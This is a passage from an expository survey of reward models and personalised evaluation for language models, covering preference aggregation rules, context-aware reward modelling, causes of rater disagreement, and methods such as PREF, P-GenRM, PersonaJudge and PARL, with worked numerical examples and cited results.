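With two answers, the Borda count always agrees with the majority, but adding a third can make them disagree. Suppose some of the comparisons include a muddled version of the detailed answer, worth 0.3 to novices and 0.5 to experts. Everyone prefers the clear detailed answer to the muddled one, and novices prefer the short answer to both.

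| Answer | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats muddled | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Muddled | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The detailed answer now ranks above the short one, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, where red wins although three of the five prefer blue to red. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which other answers were in the training data. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicate answers can also change the ranking, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

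The Borda result assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score independently of the others. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. Real reward models are trained on limited data and use the same parameters to score all answers, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

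Developers often also reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training, a step that looks like data cleaning. Under the same ideal conditions, this gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The short answer wins two contests and the detailed one wins one, so this step puts the short answer back in first place.

The Borda count can serve a minority badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The high-income applicants prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves most applicants a little reading, but some poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

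The ranking matches the order of the means if differences between users add the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the other answers. This assumption is plausible when the variation comes from careless mistakes, but it is wrong for the heat-pump question, where the users who value the detailed answer most are those who value the short one least.

### Choosing a context, then judging within it

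Instead of averaging over the context z, an evaluator can state it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits evaluation into two steps. The evaluator first chooses a context, or assigns probabilities to several, and then judges the answers within each one.

They also show how errors in the two steps add up. Let Δ(z) be how much better one answer is than another in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the request. Hats mark the evaluator's estimates. The error in the overall difference is at most

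Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error from judging badly within a context, and the second is the error from guessing the context badly.

In the heat-pump example, the detailed answer's lead is −0.1 for novices and 0.7 for experts, or 0.22 overall. Suppose an evaluator thinks that 80% of users are novices and that the lead for experts is 0.5. It then estimates the overall lead as 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. The judging error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the context error is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.12. These add up to the full error of 0.20. In other cases the two errors may partly cancel, so the formula gives an upper limit on the total error.

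A more specific context makes judging easier but is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context is "this user prefers the detailed answer", which leaves nothing to judge but is as hard to infer as the original verdict. Separating the task of finding the context from the task of judging the answers helps if some less specific contexts, such as "the user is a heating engineer", are easy to obtain and still settle many comparisons.

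### Preference reversals

This approach depends on evaluators changing their verdict when the context changes. Many datasets can't test this, because one answer is better in almost any context. Pitis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same request and the same two answers, but the context in each makes a different answer better. In one pair, the request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition.

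Each context comes in two versions, a one-sentence criterion and a longer scenario. An evaluator that ignores the context scores 50%. On samples of 100, people agreed with the intended choice 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

Pitis and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these reversals and some general preference data. The table gives the model's pairwise accuracy when its input included the context. Multifaceted Bench is a separate dataset in which the context is a set of standing instructions to the chatbot.

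| Evaluator | Reversals, criteria | Reversals, scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before this training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| 7B context-aware reward model | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The results on the reversals make the new model look better than it is, because it had trained on examples made the same way. The training still added 11 points on Multifaceted Bench, which is a fairer test.

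The older models sometimes ignored the context. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to favour bad answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with one dataset's original preferences 87% of the time. The context-aware model agreed 29% of the time, which is much better but far from a full reversal.

Getting the right context was harder. For 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 guessed a context from the request and the two answers, which raised the context-aware model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%. That context may have given away the choice, so 90.9% isn't achievable in practice. Still, it shows how much depends on the context, and the judging step worked well on these data.

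### What later work has changed

Evaluators have become better at applying a stated criterion. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to follow principles written in plain language, such as avoiding jargon. On 50 principles absent from its training data, it ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. Three ordinary reward models scored 63% to 71%. GPT-4.1 was one of four models used to produce the correct rankings, which probably helped its score, although people checked the rankings afterwards.

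Evaluators still have trouble finding the relevant part of a long context. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave them profiles of invented users, each with about 200 statements of values and four style preferences. The best evaluators chose the right answer less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but over 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. The second figure is so high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant statements. Still, adding true but irrelevant statements made the same choices much harder. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, evaluators tended to choose the one that matched the style.

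*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the user's preference in the request. They collected four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then had models rewrite each request four ways, so that each answer was the best one for one version. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Of 24 reward models, the best at comparing two answers picked the better one 70% of the time. The best at choosing among all four, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was right 49% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. It ranked the four answers identically for three wordings of the same request only 16% of the time.

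A user's past choices can also show an evaluator what that user wants. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) swapped the labels on a user's example pairs, so that the rejected answer appeared as the preferred one. This rarely changed the verdicts of personalised reward models. An evaluator that does better when given a user's past choices may therefore be using something other than the user's preference, such as the topics the examples cover.

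These studies used synthetic preferences, so the right verdict could be known. They also used models well behind the best of late 2026, and current models probably make fewer errors once they have a clear criterion. But even a better judge can't infer from the question "How does a heat pump work?" whether the user is an engineer.

### Why raters disagree

If raters disagreed mostly out of carelessness, averaging their scores would be right, because their mistakes would tend to cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of answer pairs, most of them responding to real users' requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where no rater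 had more than a slight preference.

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes from 100 disagreements in each collection. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check that they could apply the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. These are the main causes, and a disagreement can have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
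| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The other causes mostly concern refusals, such as which of two refusals is better.

Taste and style were the most common causes of disagreement. About a fifth of the disagreements involved an underspecified request. For example, one answer responded to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" as a request for an introduction, and the other as a request to act like the database program. A clearer request could settle such disagreements, as could the follow-up answers that Malaviya and colleagues gave to judges. Extra detail about the task would not settle a disagreement about taste, such as which of two poems is better. Raters also disagree about errors because some miss them or consider them less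 serious. These disagreements often have a right answer that more careful rating would find.

The categories overlap in practice. Zhang and colleagues count technical level as a matter of style, but whether a simple explanation of Schrödinger's cat is better depends on what the user already knows, which the request could have stated. The raters also hadn't written the requests and may have imagined different users, so these percentages don't show how often actual users would disagree.

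Standard evaluators don't show when raters disagree about which answer is better. An LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. The gap between reward models' scores for the two answers was also similar whether or not raters agreed, even when the models were trained on every rater's vote instead of the majority vote.

One overall score can penalise a reasonable way of handling disagreement between users. On underspecified requests, an LLM judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, but only 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks. This would make the rankings more reliable, but the benchmarks would no longer show how well a model handles differences between users. Reporting scores on divisive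 requests separately would keep that information.

### The case for one score

A chatbot often has to answer before it knows anything about the user, and a help page has to serve everyone who opens it. In both cases, someone has to choose one default answer, and a score that combines results across groups of users is a sensible way to choose it.

Tailoring answers to a guess about the user can even be worse than a good default. Suppose a chatbot guesses whether each user is a novice or an expert and is right with probability q for both groups. The mean value of its answers is

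0.6 × (0.6q + 0.5(1 − q)) + 0.4 × (0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)) = 0.38 + 0.34q

This exceeds 0.66, the value of giving everyone the detailed answer, only if q is above about 82%. A less accurate guess isn't worth acting on because experts lose so much when they get the short answer.

The Borda count also has an advantage as a way to choose a default. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours answers acceptable to many people over those that a narrow majority likes and everyone else dislikes. Critics object that this rewards blandness. With the mean, a small group with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

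A public ranking needs one number for each model if it is to put them in order. Someone who must choose one model for a whole company may find that number more useful than a long table. But the number can be misleading as a measure of average benefit. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes, so the same analysis applies with models in place of answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value this can lose in the worst case. They assume that values run from 0 to 1 and that users choose more consistently when the difference in value is larger:

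P(user picks a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

With β = 5, for example, a user who values one answer 0.2 more than another picks it 73% of the time. For a ranking by Borda count, the best option's average value can be at most

(β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

times that of the winner, or about 6.4 times for β = 5. If each user makes only one comparison, no way of combining the votes can guarantee a factor below the square root of this, about 2.5. These limits cover every possible population, including very unusual ones, so they don't suggest that Chatbot Arena's leader is several times worse than another model. They do show that more votes won't necessarily fix the ranking. Gölz and colleagues also find that the result can depend heavily on which pairs voters see, a concern because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

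### Distributions and group scores

A reward model can output a range of values for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict either a mean and a variance or the probability of each of several possible scores. In their dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the models had no information about which criterion each rater had used.

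The models' scores reflected the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, the answer itself explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, but 89% on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The version that predicts probabilities did so 32% of the time using average scores, but only 13% using the lowest 1% of each answer's range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66% with either method, two points below the standard model's.

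Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on individual raters' votes. It chose the preferred answer as often as a standard reward model did, about 66% of the time on MultiPref. Given one divisive pair and one on which raters agreed, it identified the divisive one about 62% of the time, while the standard models did slightly worse than guessing. That is accurate enough to select pairs for a person to check, but not to decide whether a particular pair is divisive.

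Separate distributions for each answer still don't show whether different users need different answers. In the heat-pump example, 60% of users value the short answer at 0.6 and 40% at 0.2, while 60% value the detailed answer at 0.5 and 40% at 0.9. The same figures fit another population:

| Share of users | Value of short answer | Value of detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
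| 40% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In this population, 80% of users prefer the detailed answer, compared with 40% in the original example. To tell the two populations apart, an evaluator needs to know how each user values both answers.

Separate scores for novices and experts show a developer how well each answer serves each group. If the detailed answer scores 0.5 with novices and 0.9 with experts, while the other answer scores 0.6 and 0.2, the developer can tell that the detailed answer is the safer default and that experts gain most from tailoring. A public ranking could also list each model's scores with novices and experts beside its overall score, so that readers could apply their own weights.

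The groups don't have to be known in advance. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the votes come from K hidden groups, each with its own reward function, and lets the request x determine how much each group counts:

P(a beats b) = Σ wₖ(x) / (1 + exp(−(rₖ(x, a) − rₖ(x, b))))

The weights wₖ(x) add up to 1. The model has to infer the groups from the votes, so they may not match any description a user would recognise. Members of even a well-chosen group will differ. Some heating engineers, for example, will want the short answer because they are reading on a phone at work, and only an evaluator with information about the individual user could account for this.

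## How can an evaluator be given one user's preferences?

In preference-conditioned evaluation, the evaluator receives a user profile along with the request and the answer. The profile can be a sentence describing the user's tastes, a record of the answers they chose and rejected, or their old emails. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era*, point out that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text suits them. An evaluator that works from a profile is a substitute for asking that user.

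### Keeping personalisation apart from quality

A judge that gives one score for how well a text suits a user may simply reward good writing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this with AuPEL, an early method for evaluating personalised text with an LLM judge. AuPEL compares the same two texts on three criteria and shows the judge different information for each criterion.

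| Criterion | What the judge sees besides the two texts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Nothing | Which text is more fluent and cohesive? |
| Relevance | The request | Which text is more relevant to the request? |
| Personalisation | Texts that the user wrote earlier | Which text is more likely to be by the same author? |

The judge can't favour the user's style when it compares quality, because it isn't given the user's writing. The separation also catches texts that are personal but off topic, such as Wang and colleagues' example of a book review that describes how much the user's two-year-old daughter likes a toy. The judge makes each comparison 40 times, half with the texts in reverse order, and AuPEL combines the verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss.

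Wang and colleagues tested AuPEL on product reviews, Reddit comments and office emails, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They trained several sizes of T5, an older language model, to write like particular users. Given one text by the user and one by the largest T5, the judge identified the user's text about 90% of the time. Trained human raters did so about 70% of the time, but they didn't know the user either.

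This task may have been easy because the judge only had to tell a person's writing from an old model's. A better test compared two texts by the same T5 model, one written with access to the user's earlier writing and the other with access to somebody else's. On personalisation, AuPEL preferred the first text in 68.3% of cases and the second in 26.8%. On quality, the split was much closer, at 53.6% to 44.6%. The personalisation verdict therefore did depend on the user, though much less reliably than one might infer from the 90%. This may be partly because T5 made little use of the earlier writing.

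Newer judges still confuse the two criteria when they give one overall score. *APM* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b score the personalisation of answers from two Qwen models that had no information about the user. The model with 27 billion parameters scored 16% to 30% higher than the one with 0.8 billion. Instructing a model to write as if it knew the user well also raised its score.

*APM* avoids this by scoring separate principles of style, each of which a user is equally likely to favour or oppose. Suppose an answer gets s out of 10 for following a principle. It then earns s from a user who favours the principle and 11 − s from one who opposes it. A model that ignores the user can expect

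½s + ½(11 − s) = 5.5

however well it writes, so only a model that adapts to users can do better.

### Stated preferences

The simplest kind of profile is a preference in the user's own words, which the judge reads along with the request and the answer. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a judge gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for whether the answer recognises the preference, whether its content fits the preference, and whether it helps. An answer that begins "Since you don't like fish" and then recommends grilled salmon would score high on recognition and low on fit.

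Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, turn the preference into a rubric in three stages:

1. A model reads only the request and lists what any good answer should do. This general guideline has about ten criteria on average.
2. A model reads the user's profile, reorders or reweights the criteria, and adds any that are missing.
3. A judge reads the request, the profile, the personalised guideline and an answer, and gives the answer a score.

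The general guideline doesn't depend on the user, so evaluators can reuse it for everyone who makes the same request. Anyone can also compare it with the personalised version to see what the profile changed. Fu and colleagues set two limits on these changes. Evaluators must never excuse a factual error because the answer suits the user, and a new criterion may not contradict the general ones without a reason.

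Suppose two tenants both type, "Reply to my landlord in two sentences. Turn down the rent rise, but keep us on good terms." One has told the assistant, "I text my landlord and hate stiff language." The other has said, "I keep everything with my landlord formal." The general guideline is the five-criterion rubric used earlier for this request, and all the weights are invented.

| Criterion | General weight | Informal tenant | Formal tenant |
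|---|---|---|---|
| Is two sentences long | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearly refuses the rent rise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has a friendly tone | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Contains no threats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is ready to send | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads like a text message | – | 2 | – |
| Uses formal wording without contractions | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 10 |

Four criteria stay the same, because both tenants need a short, clear, usable refusal that doesn't threaten anyone. The profile changes the weight of friendliness and adds one criterion about style.

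Reply B was "Hi, we can't agree to the rent rise, sorry. We like renting from you and hope to carry on as we are." A new reply, D, is "Thank you for your letter, but we are unable to accept the proposed rent increase. We have enjoyed living here and hope to remain your tenants." Both meet all five general criteria, so they get the same score under the general guideline. If a reply's score is the share of the total weight it earns, B gets 12/12 for the informal tenant and D gets 10/12 (83%). For the formal tenant, D gets 10/10 and B gets 8/10 (80%).

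Under the formal tenant's profile, reply A, the five-sentence letter with unfilled placeholders, still scores only 7/10. Its formal wording earns the two extra points, but it fails on length and on being ready to send. PREF's own judge would read the same guideline but give one overall score instead of adding up weights.

Fu and colleagues tested PREF on 200 questions from PrefEval, a benchmark in which each question comes with a user's preference and four possible answers, only one of which suits the user. For instance, someone who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish to try. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

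| Model | Default prompt | One-sentence reminder of the preference | PREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 84% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 34% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 91% | 97% |

The reminder accounts for most of the improvement, and PREF adds another 4 to 8 points. Fu and colleagues copied the figures in the first two columns from the paper that introduced PrefEval, so differences in procedure could explain some of PREF's lead.

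The judge also scored answers with the general guideline alone. Llama 3 70B was about 97% accurate with or without the personalised guideline, which helped the smaller Llama model more. The 70B model could hardly have done so well without knowing the preference, so its prompt probably still included the user's profile. If so, a strong judge that knows the preference may not need a personalised guideline to apply it, at least on questions with one clearly suitable answer.

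The second stage added few criteria, fewer than one per question when run with GPT-4.1 Mini. About a quarter of those criteria were exclusions, such as foods to avoid. The general guidelines contained no exclusions, as one would expect, because they were written from the request alone, which gives no reason to rule out fish.

Fu and colleagues base their method on the idea that one complete answer would satisfy a user with unlimited patience, so personalisation mainly means putting the right things first. This idea works for advice on what to see in Kyoto, but not for tone, because a letter can't be both casual and formal.

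A stated preference can also be incomplete or too general. An evaluator can't tell from "I keep everything formal" whether the tenant would like to mention the broken boiler. The same person may want different things at different times, such as short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. If the tenant's profile listed a preference for detailed letters, the evaluator would have to recognise that the two-sentence limit in this request overrides it.

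### Past judgements

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to explain their taste. An evaluator can learn which criteria matter to them from their past choices and ratings, even if they have never stated them.

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) learns how much each person cares about each question in a fixed set. An LLM answers nine questions about a conversation with an AI system, on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and how good the citations are. For each question, it gives a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one. A small neural network uses these probabilities to predict the score a particular human judge would give. Some of the network's parameters are shared by all judges, and others are specific to each judge.

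A simplified linear version shows what the two kinds of parameter do. If aᵢ is the LLM's score on question i, the prediction for judge j is

score = Σ (wᵢ + vᵢⱼ) × aᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight that judges in general give the question and vᵢⱼ is judge j's departure from it. Suppose a conversation gets 4 for naturalness and 2 for conciseness, and both have a shared weight of 0.5. The prediction for a typical judge is 3. For a judge who gives 0.3 more weight to conciseness and 0.3 less to naturalness, it is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. Mehri and Eskenazi's regressions described differences between dialogue raters in a similar way, but used the raters' own scores on each criterion as inputs.

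The network predicted overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4 with a root-mean-square error below 0.5, about half that of the LLM's predictions without the network. Some of that gain may come from matching the LLM's scores to human scores in general, so it's unclear how much the judge-specific parameters contributed. The method also needs ratings from each new judge, and it can only reweight the nine questions, not add one for something else the judge cares about.

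*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the evaluator write criteria for each user and request instead of using a fixed list. The evaluator is a generative reward model, so it writes out an evaluation before giving a score. It reads the new request, the candidate answers, a sample of the user's earlier choices and any stated preferences. It then describes what this user probably wants in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores the answers.

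Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after a filter has removed unsuitable ones.
2. It practises working out preferences from a few past choices, without seeing any stated ones. A reward encourages it to find the right preferences and pick the right answer.
3. It practises on increasingly difficult pairs, with a reward only for picking the right answer.

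The reward in the second stage is

reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct

The reward for an evaluation has two parts, "coverage" and "correct". Coverage is an LLM judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's explicit preferences, some of which a model had to make up. "Correct" is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation with a coverage of 0.6 that scores the chosen answer higher gets a reward of 1.3, while one with full coverage that scores the other answer higher gets 0.5. Accuracy was lower when Zhang and colleagues removed either part.

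To deal with short histories, P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users. It sorts users into 50 groups according to their inferred preferences and finds the nearest users within the group. It then evaluates the answer m times from the user's own history and once from the preferences of each of n similar users:

final score = (sum of own scores / m) + (sum of similar users' scores / n)

The average from the user's own evaluations and the average from similar users' evaluations count equally, so similar users' preferences can override the user's. If a tenant's own evaluations score the informal reply 0.5 points higher and those of similar users score the formal one 0.8 points higher, the formal reply ranks first.

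The next table gives pairwise accuracy on two collections of real people's choices, which earlier researchers had filtered to keep users with distinctive preferences. In the PRISM dataset, people also described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. All the evaluators have 8 billion parameters.

| Evaluator | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
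| Ordinary reward model without user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, an earlier personalised reward model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 evaluations from the user's history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 from the user's history and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

A single evaluation by P-GenRM beat the ordinary reward model by about 5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. The ordinary model, which had learned what people in these collections tend to prefer, was much better than the untrained judge. Much of P-GenRM's improvement over that judge therefore doesn't require knowing who the user is.

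Evaluations from similar users helped when added to the user's own, but used alone they did worse than the ordinary reward model. When Zhang and colleagues used 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy fell to 72.6% and 64.6%. The best mixture performed about the same as 32 evaluations from the user's own history, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer evaluations.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on new users with short histories, for whom no human rankings existed. Six models answered the questions, and three other models scored the answers with personalised rubrics to produce the ranking treated as correct. P-GenRM's average Spearman correlation with this ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a Qwen model almost 30 times its size. The reported correlations are consistent with one ranking of six models in each of three subject areas. With six models, the correlation can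 change only in steps of about 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead of 0.019 equals a single step in one subject area. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method works for users with short histories.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, skip the rubric and predict a person's verdict directly. They allow "neutral" as a verdict, because a person may have no preference between two answers. The prediction takes two rounds:

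1. The model sees examples of the person's past verdicts and predicts whether they will have a preference in a new case.
2. If it predicts that they will, it sees examples in which the person preferred one answer, and predicts which answer they will choose this time.

The 32 trained annotators in the study made 4,200 judgements about which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. They also watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. A program recorded what they clicked and how long they looked at each part of the screen. He and colleagues gave four LLMs different combinations of this information, with one to eight examples. These are the average accuracies, where guessing among the three verdicts gives 33%:

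| What the model saw about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past verdicts and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past verdicts and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the screen records. The screen records generally lowered accuracy. The recommended version, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with explanations, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Most of the benefit came from the first four examples.

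The examples carried information about the individual. When He and colleagues replaced them with another annotator's examples, average accuracy fell by about 3 points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness. But PersonaJudge did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most frequent verdict. One reason may be that its first round of example selection balances neutral verdicts against preferences as far as possible, which hides how often the person is neutral.

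He and colleagues also looked at the cases in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, where knowing the individual matters most. The method gave the annotator's exact verdict in 36% to 37% of these cases. This is little better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time, although they stress that predicting the majority verdict would always be wrong here.

It is hard to say how much better any method could do, because nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again. The models are also well behind the best of 2026. A newer model might learn more from the same examples, but the verdicts in them would still partly reflect haste or indecision.

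### Past writing

Many users have never rated an answer but have written hundreds of emails or reviews. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, use such texts to build a rubric with a method called PARL. A model reads up to ten of a user's recent texts, along with the task each one was written for, and proposes criteria that each describe a single feature. An LLM then checks every criterion against every one of those texts. PARL keeps a criterion only if

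texts that meet it / texts checked ≥ τ

The threshold τ can be as high as 1, in which case every text must meet the criterion. A new text's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

The consistency check removes criteria that describe only one unusual text, but it keeps bland criteria such as "Is written in clear English", which almost any text will pass. It can also discard real habits. If someone follows a habit in 95% of their texts, the chance that all ten texts show it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

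A strict threshold also removes habits that depend on the recipient. Suppose eight of the informal tenant's ten saved messages are formal emails to his bank and two are casual texts to his landlord. "Uses no contractions" is true of 80% of the messages, so a threshold of 1 discards it. A threshold of 0.8 would keep it, and the rubric would penalise the casual reply he wants. PARL's tests avoid most of this problem because each one concerns a single kind of writing.

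To get rid of the bland criteria, Qiu and colleagues train the model that writes the rubrics. They take another text by the user, which the model hasn't seen, and texts that five generation methods produced for the same task. Most of these are imitations based on the user's earlier writing. A good rubric should score the user's text above all five, and the training objective measures this as

separation = Π 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (S(own) − S(other))))

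S is a text's score on the rubric, and Π multiplies the terms for the five other texts. Each term is 0.5 if the user's text and the other text score the same, and approaches 1 as the user's text scores further above the other. If the user's text scores 0.1 higher than each of the other five, each term is about 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If all six texts score the same, the product is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. Because the terms are multiplied, a rubric gets little credit for scoring the user's text above four of the others if the fifth scores well above it.

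The reward has two versions. PARL-A multiplies the separation by the score of the user's text, so it also favours rubrics that this text largely satisfies. PARL-B omits this factor. Both versions reduce the reward for a rubric with fewer than two criteria.

The trained model had 8 billion parameters. The table compares PARL-A with a much larger Qwen model that wrote rubrics without this training. It shows how many of the users' own texts met every criterion in their user's rubric, and how many texts from the most successful of seven generation methods did.

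| Task | Untrained 235B: own text | Untrained 235B: best other method | PARL-A: own text | PARL-A: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 79.4% | 78.7% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Reddit posts | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| News headlines | 76.5% | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.4% |

PARL-A's rubrics favoured the user's own text in all three tasks, by 2 to 8 points. They were much better at detecting generic writing. Only 22% to 33% of texts produced without user information met every criterion. PARL-A also produced a usable rubric for at least 99% of users, compared with 82% to 87% for the larger untrained model.

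Training failed without the separation objective. When the reward depended only on how well the user's own text scored, the model wrote about ten criteria per user that nearly every review and headline could pass, whether a person or a model had written it.

Qiu and colleagues also gave an ordinary LLM judge the same earlier texts and asked for one score from 1 to 5. The judge worked reasonably well on Amazon reviews. On Reddit posts, some generic texts scored higher than the user's own, and the scores for headlines showed no clear pattern. A judge may therefore need more than old texts and an instruction to work out the user's preferences.

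The amount of the user's writing matters too. For Amazon reviews, using the user's own text scored 0.7 points below the best other method when the model saw two earlier reviews, but 0.2 points above it with five, 1.9 with eight and 2.6 with ten. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work poorly for new users, and that it treats preferences as fixed although people's tastes change.

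A more basic problem is that writing like a user is different from writing what the user wants to read. PARL and AuPEL both treat the user's own text as the best possible answer. This is a fair starting point when an assistant drafts something the user will send under their own name. Even then, someone who writes clumsy emails may ask for help because they want a better one. If the formal tenant tends to misspell "receive", a perfect imitation of his style would include a mistake he would rather avoid.

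The assumption is much weaker when the user is the reader. A heating engineer who writes two-line emails may still want a detailed explanation of a new refrigerant. Her emails contain some useful clues, such as the technical terms she knows, but their length isn't evidence of how long an answer she wants.

### Comparing the sources of information

Most of these results come from different datasets, so they can't show which source of information is best. Zhang and colleagues made a small direct comparison before training P-GenRM. They gave o3 different facts about the users in a sample of PRISM and measured how often it picked the answer each user preferred.

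| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and employment | 63.3% |
| The user's own weights for qualities such as factuality | 63.6% |
| A description that o3 inferred from past conversations | 64.0% |
| The user's stated instructions for how an AI should answer | 64.2% |
| The inferred description, the instructions and the weights | 66.2% |

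No single source added more than 2 points, and the sources differed too little to rank with confidence. The combination added almost 4 points, which suggests that stated preferences and past conversations provide partly different information. The comparison didn't include samples of the user's own writing.

The sources also become available at different times. A new user can state a preference in one sentence, while PersonaJudge needed about four past verdicts to get most of its benefit and PARL needed at least five texts to favour the user's own writing. An evaluator could start with the user's stated preferences and add the other evidence as it accumulates.

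The evaluator would then need a rule for conflicting evidence about what the user wants. If a tenant who usually writes formally requests a letter and types "keep it casual this time", that instruction should outweigh a hundred formal emails, because it is about this letter. But if he chose a formal style in his profile two years ago and has rejected every formal draft since, his recent choices are probably the better guide.

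## How can a preference-conditioned evaluator be checked?

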